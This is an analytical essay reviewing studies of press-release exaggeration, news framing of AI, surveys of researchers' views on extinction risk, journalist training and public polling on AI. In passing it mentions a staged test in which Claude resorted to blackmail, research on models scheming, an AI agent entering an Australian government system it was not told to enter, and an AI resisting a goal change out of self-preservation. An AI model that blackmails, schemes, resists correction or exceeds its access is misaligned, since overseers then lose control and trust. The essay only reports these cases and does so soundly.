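The best evidence on press releases is about health, not AI. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health-related studies, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal paper.

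The coders rated claims about causes on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A second coder checked more than a fifth of the material. The two coders agreed 91% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.88.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't |
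|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Findings from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters added some exaggeration, but much of the exaggeration critics blame on the media was already in the universities' press releases. Exaggerating didn't clearly win the universities more coverage. At least one news story followed 57% of the releases that overstated a cause, compared with 50% of those that didn't. A difference of that size could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

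These figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The press officer and the reporter may each have exaggerated an exciting result independently, or the scientist may have oversold it to both of them.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to settle this by suggesting changes to real press releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication. For each release, the researchers randomly suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause, both changes, or only a harmless synonym. The press officers could refuse the suggestions. Coders who didn't know what had been suggested for each release then read 2,257 news items.

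News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching wording for the press release, and 52% when they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but it came entirely from releases for which they had suggested both changes, where 62% of headlines matched. Suggesting the new wording alone didn't help (49%). The differences in how often the main claims of news stories matched the evidence (62% against 60%) and in how often stories included a caveat about causes (15% against 10%) could both be due to chance.

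Many press officers had already become more careful, so the trial had little room to show an effect. Among releases about observational studies, which can't establish causes by themselves, about 70% of headlines were suitably cautious without a suggestion and 76% with one. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* similarly reports that the share of releases overstating causation fell from 28% to 13% after the 2014 study came out, though with so few releases this drop too might be due to chance.

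Adams and colleagues also grouped the news by what the releases contained when issued, and found much larger gaps. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. But press officers had chosen that wording, so the explanations that weaken the 2014 study apply here too. The figures for caveats are more convincing. When the release included a caveat or similar statement about causes, about 20% of news items did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. Reporters rarely write such statements unprompted, so the ones that appeared very likely came from the release, although most news items left them out.

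When releases were compared by the wording they were randomly assigned, the trial found no loss of coverage from careful wording, and 55% made the news either way. If the same is true of releases about AI, that would be useful for AI laboratories to know.

The findings of the 2014 study of health press releases may not apply to AI. A university's health release usually describes a finished paper that other scientists have reviewed. An AI laboratory often announces a product it has tested itself, and the closest thing to a paper is a system card it also wrote. Anyone repeating the study on AI would have to compare launch posts with system cards and outside tests. They would also have to make difficult judgments about what counts as exaggeration, such as whether OpenAI exaggerated when it reported GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and left out the 62.7% figure.

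*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied company influence on AI news by looking at whom reporters cite. Graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including its academic inventors, 71% were mainly positive. The share was 46% among articles that also cited people without a stake, and 12% among those that cited nobody with a stake.

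This looks like a strong effect of sources on tone, but the tone a reporter has in mind could also determine the choice of sources. A reporter writing about a promising product will call whoever built it, while one investigating a failure may look for its victims. Reporters also supplied criticism themselves, which made about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties mainly negative. This was much more common in the New York Times (38%) than in the Wall Street Journal (7%).

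### AI coverage before and after ChatGPT

In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen published an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry.

Even a few years later, the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent from the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, all of which predate ChatGPT. Writers who used the terms tended to be criticising hype. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity and five mentioned massive job losses, while over half discussed AI's shortcomings.

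*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The study collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. A program labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning, which has a speaker and a topic.

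The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, while the share containing language about danger, crime or deception rose only modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles with such language therefore rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380, so a regular reader would have come across far more of them.

The program couldn't distinguish sentences that presented AI as a danger from those that presented it as protection against one, so two people read 200 of the danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats, with no account of what AI might do to whom, roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. The study ends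 in May 2023, just as the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, so it leaves out most of the coverage that followed.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics such as Lennard say that talk of apocalypse distracts from the harm AI already does. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the same criticism of the news, saying that stories of AI wiping out humanity "overshadow" problems such as bias. If these stories did so by taking up more coverage, extinction should account for a large share of reporting on AI's harms.

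Up to late 2024, English-language news articles about harms from AI covered existential risk much less often than societal or legal harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 16,312 such articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and categorise the harms they reported. Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles; legal and rights problems, including privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%; and existential risk in 7.2%.

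GPT-4o was mediocre at classifying harms. The researchers checked it against 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, and kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of their examples. Still, if it missed 30% of the mentions of existential risk and made no other mistakes, the true share would be only about 10%. Paywalls were probably a bigger problem, since the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted.

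Another paper from the same team shows how much the results depend on the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a different list to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, 20% of these articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but that figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone, because the category also includes ordinary unreliability. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction, and left-leaning ones about unreliability, for example that users could easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

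*Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media (2026)* also fits the low figure. It identifies six main narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024, including surveillance and technology as business. None is specifically about extinction, though one is "AI versus human".

Environmental damage is the critics' strongest example. Only 1.9% of the articles in the 27-country study mentioned it, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk. But a low count doesn't show that coverage of existential risk pushed it out. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same outlets over time and check whether stories about data centres become rarer as stories about extinction become more common. The counts also give a front-page warning the same weight as a passing mention in the twentieth paragraph. They end two years before the resignations, incidents and public warnings of autumn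 2026, so they can't show what the coverage of those months displaced.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes and Gilardi studied whether extinction stories displace readers' other worries and found that they did not.

The people who write about long-term risk may be an unusual group. In *Setting the AI Agenda (2024)*, a study of 74 Swedish articles, academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group. Politicians and people from non-profit groups never wrote about long-term risk. The people who did were most often mathematicians, economists and philosophers. One mathematician wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles, which shows how noticeable one person can be in the debate in a country with a small press.

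### Whether companies set the agenda

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone mentioned, 3.5% came from civil society organisations. The Times tended to call industry insiders "AI experts", but in one article it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are.

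Vicsek and colleagues found company people in 155 of their 208 articles, independent researchers and engineers in 134, and activists in eight. Reporters did look beyond companies, then, but mostly to other technical people, and they may rely on a small number of them. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space that British and American media gave to such experts over 30 years. The reporters are a small group too. In another study that Ryazanov and colleagues review, one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles. An organisation that wants to improve coverage of AGI might therefore do better to brief a few dozen reporters thoroughly than to send a release to thousands.

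It is less clear that companies control what reporters conclude. Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute, judged from the research as a whole that coverage often takes industry's claims at face value. But Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than hype in coverage from the year before ChatGPT. Magalhães and Smit, who studied coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, also dispute that journalists have systematically hyped AI. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães argues that journalists have served the industry in another way, by treating AI's arrival as inevitable and giving too little space to people who want to resist it.

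Watters's *Expecting AGI* analyses how American national newspapers present AGI as urgent and inevitable. A reporter can be very critical of OpenAI and still present AGI this way. Such an article might explain the danger well but leave out the question campaigners most want people to ask, which is whether anyone should build AGI at all.

Companies have most clearly influenced the news agenda through their products. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, half to three quarters of the AI articles on most of the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied mentioned it by name. OpenAI probably didn't need a clever press release to get this coverage, because reporters and their readers could try the chatbot themselves. An organisation with only an argument to offer has no equivalent way to increase coverage sixfold, although the study can't isolate ChatGPT's effect.

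### Eighteen pitfalls as a coding scheme

Kapoor and Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, read more than 50 articles about AI from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022) lists the problems that kept recurring. They meant the list for reporters and readers, but researchers can also use it as a coding scheme by turning each pitfall into a yes-or-no question.

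| Group | Does the article... |
|---|---|
| Comparing AI with people | 1. describe AI as acting on its own? 2. use pictures of robots when there is no robot in the story? 3. imply that AI learns as people do? 4. compare AI's skill with a person's without saying how narrow the task was? |
| Making inflated or untestable claims | 5. call AI revolutionary without evidence? 6. repeat comparisons with electricity or the industrial revolution? 7. predict progress without evidence? 8. make false claims about what a tool does? 9. misreport a study? 10. use grand words for routine operations? |
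| Relying on interested people | 11. treat company staff or a tool's inventors as neutral? 12. reuse phrases from company publicity? |
| Neglecting limitations | 13. omit them? 14. play them down or leave them to the end? 15. dismiss the experts who raise them as "skeptics"? 16. ignore the human work involved? 17. give accuracy figures without conditions? 18. call AI an unknowable black box? |

A New York Times feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, software that marks schoolwork, is a good test. For pitfall 12, the coder compares the article with the company's publicity. The answer is yes, because the reporter wrote that Bakpax could "read students' handwriting and auto-grade schoolwork", and Kapoor and Narayanan found those terms on an archived copy of the company's website. For pitfall 9, the coder reads the study that the article cites as evidence that machine-learning systems can teach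 better than human tutors. The answer is again yes, because the study never mentions machine learning.

Pitfall 1 is harder to judge. The article says AI is "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading", and Kapoor and Narayanan count this as attributing agency to AI. A second coder could reasonably object that people describe ordinary machines, such as dishwashers, in the same way. The software only compared pupils' answers with correct ones it had been given, but a reader might well have assumed that anyway. Such language isn't always hype. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which summarises a study of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, notes that writers also use human-like descriptions as shorthand or to criticise AI.

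Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in the Bakpax article, including repeats of the same pitfall. They report no measure of agreement between coders and don't explain how they chose the 50 articles, so their list is more useful as a guide to possible problems than as evidence of how common they are. They list pitfalls 1, 2, 5, 12, 13 and 14 as the most frequent on a slide shown in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*.

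Parts of the list are also dated. Its example of pitfall 7 is a 2021 prediction in the New York Times that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out two months after Kapoor and Narayanan published the list. The pitfall still applies because the reporter gave no evidence, but coders need to remember that an unsupported prediction can come true. Pitfall 1 needs more revision, because AI agents now work for long periods with little supervision. A reporter who writes that OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government system is accurately describing what happened.

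Most of the examples are about exaggerated benefits, but several pitfalls apply equally to exaggerated danger. Repeating that Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of tests, without explaining how Anthropic set up the scenario, is an example of pitfall 17. For news about AI risk, coders would probably want to add a nineteenth question on whether the headline presents a staged test as a real event.

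## What surveys and interviews with researchers and journalists show

Reporters tend to quote a small circle of AI researchers, some of whom warn of extinction, and a reader could easily assume that they speak for the whole field. Surveys of researchers can check this, but people cite two of the largest for opposite conclusions. In one, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In the other, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These results could both be true of the same people, since a researcher can see a 10% chance of such an outcome and still worry more about something else.

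### What most worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger survey, which University College London (UCL) ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted online since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The paper's 7.6% response rate is the share of invited people who started the survey, while the analysed responses came from 4.3% of those invited.

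Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates. They included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences, so the survey isn't a good guide to what staff at the leading laboratories think.

A total of 3,718 people answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into draft categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 categories. Each answer could go in up to three.

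| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that existential risk is much more prominent in the media and in policy than in researchers' own priorities. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in a piece headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

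The survey can't support that headline, because it didn't ask whether existential risk worries people at all. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and all are nearly certain it will flood elections with fake videos. If asked what worries them most, they might all write "fake videos". The survey would then record no concern about extinction, even though every researcher put the chance at 5%.

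The results also depend on how the answers were categorised. Existential risk came sixteenth, but with 51 categories, no single one was likely to score very highly. The paper adds up four kinds of bad use to reach nearly 25% of answers. Adding up existential risk, alignment and disempowerment gives at most 8.4%. Some of those answers are about ordinary failures of control, but the team also filed some answers that belong with them elsewhere. For example, it put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", a separate category with 1.6%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, also notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a specific case. Someone afraid of terrorists engineering a virus with AI could well have been counted under "malicious use". The paper doesn't report any measure of agreement between coders.

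Still, extinction was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024 under any reasonable regrouping. This is useful for reporters to know because warnings from a few famous researchers can give the opposite impression.

Researchers' disagreement about AI's dangers also comes partly from disagreement about whether AGI is coming. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey left them to decide what "AGI" meant. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't.

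The answers are now almost two and a half years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted when the first results came out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The 3% is therefore too old to quote as what researchers think today. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that surveys experts every month, which is better suited to a subject that changes this fast.

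### What happens when a survey asks for probabilities

The other survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those they contacted took part.

Participants imagined that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

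Each participant also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. The second asked how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause this. The median was 10%, and 51% answered 10% or more. The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. The median was 5%, and 41% answered 10% or more.

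The second result is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Perhaps naming a cause makes the event easier to picture. Grace and colleagues cite a far bigger effect in another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

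According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, when the results came out in January 2024, many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out that the direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment. In *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some participants' comments suggest that they had other disasters in mind.

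Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that participants received $50, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even among people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but, as Grace also says, it doesn't make the 5% a good forecast.

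These researchers' forecasts may be unreliable. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI systems have since done the mathematics. Their estimates also change quickly. In the summer of 2022, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. By October 2023, that date had moved to 2047.

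O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They aren't neutral either, since they recommend that policymakers work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Grace criticises them for their 4% response rate and for reporting no effort to measure who didn't answer. Both teams have a point, and a reader who knows only one of the surveys will get a lopsided picture.

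### How the wording decides the headline

The same survey can support headlines that AI experts are worried about catastrophic risks and that they think those risks are overstated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field (not the reporter who covered the Hinton Lectures) surveyed 111 people with AI training or experience, mostly academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is real and still find the warnings exaggerated.

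| Question | Result | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% named existential risk | Researchers aren't worried about extinction |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% said yes | Hardly any experts think AI is a bad bet |
| How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? (Grace and colleagues) | 41% to 51% answered 10% or more | Up to half of experts see a serious risk of catastrophe |
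| Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? (Severin Field) | 77% agreed | Experts call for concern about catastrophe |
| Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? (Severin Field) | 43% agreed | Many experts say AI fears are overblown |

Differently worded questions about the pace of AI development could also lead to opposite headlines. In the UCL survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, so a reporter could write that researchers want to slow down. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Since 39% chose faster progress than at the time and 35% chose slower, another reporter could write that researchers want to speed up. A researcher who prefers the current pace, or a slightly faster one, would disagree with "as quickly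 as possible" and so be counted in the first story as wanting to slow down.

The largest gap is between forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The team had found a gap of more than sixty years in both earlier rounds and couldn't fully explain it.

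A press office can prevent much of the confusion about survey results by printing the exact question beside the number. It would also help reporters to look for a second survey that asked a different question.

### What researchers know about the risks

Researchers asked to explain AGI to the public may not know the arguments themselves. Severin Field asked 111 people how well they knew certain terms, and 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. The example of the factory AI that resisted a switch from green cars to red ones illustrates a closely related idea. For *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them, the share was 58%. A third were unfamiliar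 even with "the AI alignment problem".

In the paper's detailed results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and many more had at least heard of it. The abstract wrongly states that only 21% "had heard of" it. The error is a small example of how a finding can become more dramatic within the paper itself, before any press officer or reporter is involved.

People who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Severin Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. This is the deficit model again, applied to experts instead of the public. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations between knowledge and belief were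 also weak.

He also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: three warnings and an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed people's views, but only 87 people reached this part, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Of the participants, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them didn't know the name for the idea, so vocabulary is an imperfect measure of understanding.

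O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and report that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This view was common before the progress of 2025 and 2026, so an explainer that presents it as current expert opinion would mislead people. The survey also found that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and this priority may have changed less.

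These results cast some doubt on the idea that people come to understand AI by seeing it work. AI researchers have worked with AI more than almost anyone, and they still disagree about whether AGI is coming and how dangerous it would be. In an American poll that Grace and colleagues cite, the third of voters who had tried AI were less concerned than the others, but the researchers in the survey were about as concerned as voters who had never tried it. The poll and the survey used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using AI doesn't settle people's views about its dangers, even when they understand how it works.

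### What researchers think of the public

Researchers often blame disagreement on public ignorance. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the companion report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public". Grace and colleagues asked some of their participants how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of those asked, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% answered "almost entirely". Yet the typical participant in that survey put the chance of something like extinction at 5%, which most people would find alarming.

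Researchers don't agree about what the public has misunderstood. One respondent to the UCL survey worried that people fail to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another, quoted earlier, worried that AGI was coming and nobody was ready. If an explainer corrected the mistake that the first respondent sees, the second would think it was misleading the public. Researchers can correct misunderstandings about how a neural network works, but they can't do the same for whether one will take over, because they disagree about the answer.

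People outside AI research question the model on other grounds. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM in *What Do You Think About AI?* that people hold "nuanced views" about AI that don't depend on technical knowledge. According to the Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?*, people who feel informed about a technology usually feel more positive about it, but this isn't true of AI.

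The companion report also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning consulted about how society uses AI but not about what to build. The scholars who prefer dialogue want the public consulted mainly about what to build.

Researchers and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its harms. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that benefits outweigh or balance risks, compared with 57% in an official survey of the British public. Both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The UCL team warns against comparing the two surveys too closely, because its respondents came from 92 countries.

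In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts whom it found through AI conferences. Communications of the ACM reports that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Over the next 20 years, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a later German-led survey also found experts more optimistic. But in Pew's survey, similar shares of the public (58%) and experts (56%) worried that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI. This suggests that companies can't count on better public understanding to reduce the demand for rules.

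In a study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, Bao and two colleagues grouped people statistically by the pattern of their answers. Among 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive, so "optimistic" is also too simple a description of them. A question that makes people choose between concern and excitement can't show that someone feels a lot of both, which may be the most common view among the scientists whom reporters call for comment.

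AI scientists can't count on the public's goodwill when they explain their work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. People with that doubt need evidence that AI scientists are careful more than they need an explanation of how AI works.

### What reporters lack, and who offers to help

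The earlier cases suggest that reporters who cover AI lack time, sources with no stake in the product, and ways to check claims about models they can't use. Training can save them time and introduce them to such sources, but it can't give them access to the models.

In *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (November 2025), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI describes a day-long workshop it held in Washington with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters to cover AI. The workshop included talks on AGI and jobs, chip exports, biological weapons and state law. Helen Toner of Georgetown University offered three ways to understand why experts disagree so much about when AGI will come. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI presented research on *scheming*, in which a model appears helpful while secretly pursuing its own goals. He emphasised that the behaviour appeared in stress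 tests, not in typical use.

Most headlines about Claude's blackmail test left out that kind of caveat. A reporter who has heard such a caveat explained in person, without a deadline, is more likely to ask about it next time. The workshop also introduced reporters to economists and policy specialists who don't work for AI companies. But the programme reflects what the organisers thought reporters should know, and it describes no session in which reporters explained what they needed. FAR.AI's own head and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave the talks on misaligned models. Organisers who think AI is a normal technology, or who object to building AGI at all, might have chosen other speakers.

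Nobody can tell from a list of talks whether training improves coverage. A fair test would give training places to randomly chosen applicants and compare their later articles with those of the other applicants, perhaps using Kapoor and Narayanan's eighteen questions.

### Advice on talking to the press

In *Why Talk to Journalists*, a reporter who covers AI encourages people who work on AI safety to give interviews. The reporter repeats the familiar warning that silence leaves the story to company publicists, and adds that misquotation is rarer than people fear. The essay recommends talking to experienced specialists rather than junior reporters, and advises lab staff who might one day report wrongdoing to practice with reporters first, when little is at stake.

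The essay also describes how much influence a source can have, using a CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT. An unnamed former OpenAI employee told CNN that competition between the companies was "incredibly intense". That one quotation connected the death to a wider argument about safety. The reporter writes that journalists often wouldn't notice such a connection themselves, or wouldn't have the authority to make it in their own words. So reporters need sources to make some points for them as well as to provide facts. This is encouraging for a researcher with something important to say, but company publicists can also take advantage of it.

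One reader objected to the essay's cynical account of why people talk to reporters, which included status, gossip and "slandering your enemies". The writer conceded that some sources talk for the public good. The writer also has an obvious interest in persuading more people to speak to reporters.

A researcher who spent a year discussing AI risk in Czech newspapers, on radio and on television gives different advice, which is to explain rather than persuade. When interviewers asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI, he compared it to the New York Stock Exchange. People could in theory shut the exchange down, but too many depend on it and would defend it. The comparison lets listeners think through a small version of the problem for themselves. He avoids describing a single disaster in detail, because listeners will find a way to prevent that one and conclude the danger has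 gone. He also prefers to talk about people losing control of the future rather than about everyone dying.

He turned down most requests for interviews, and he thinks the Czech debate became slightly more sensible than the English one, perhaps partly because of this approach. Nobody measured what the audience understood, so the advice is plausible but unproven. The published coverage didn't always reflect it, either. One resulting headline, in translation, had a scientist saying that AI was more likely than nuclear war to destroy us.

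## What surveys of the public show

Polls can partly show what audiences take from interviews like the Czech researcher's, but "public opinion on AI" covers at least four things: whether people have heard of AI, understand it, worry about it, and want politicians to deal with it before other problems. Pollsters need a separate question for each, and the answers differ widely.

### Awareness, understanding, worry and priority

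Almost everyone in the United States has heard of AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% answered "a lot", 48% "a little" and 3% "nothing at all". In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 26% had heard a lot and 15% had heard nothing. Awareness is lower elsewhere. Across the 25 countries in *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025), a median of 34% had heard a lot and 14% had heard nothing.

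People who have heard of AI may not have heard of AGI. Gottfried and colleagues also asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned AI agents, and neither AGI nor superintelligence came up often enough to get a category. Most Americans therefore probably have a product in mind when they tell a pollster what they think of "AI". This fits the idea that people learn about AI from working systems, but Pew hadn't asked the question before, so nobody can tell whether chatbots have replaced robots in people's answers.

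To measure understanding, a survey has to include something like a quiz. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin report published in June 2026, did this with 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025. Several of the statements were about *hallucination*, which is when an AI makes something up. 74% of people agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Only 51% rejected the claim that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. More people understood the problem than knew the word for it, since just 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating".

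People are more likely to know that chatbots make mistakes than to know how they work. *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 514 people in Denmark. While 76% correctly rejected the statement that generative AI's output is always true, only 40% knew that it writes by predicting a probable next word. On some questions, nearly half answered "don't know".

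Neither quiz tested whether people understand how humans could lose control of AI. The closest item is in the Wisconsin survey, where 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do" and 33% disagreed. Someone who believes this literally will find it hard to see how an AI could get into a government health portal that nobody had told it to enter. But the statement is ambiguous, and some who agreed may have meant only that AI has no wishes of its own.

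The usual measure of worry is a Pew question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults this question. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

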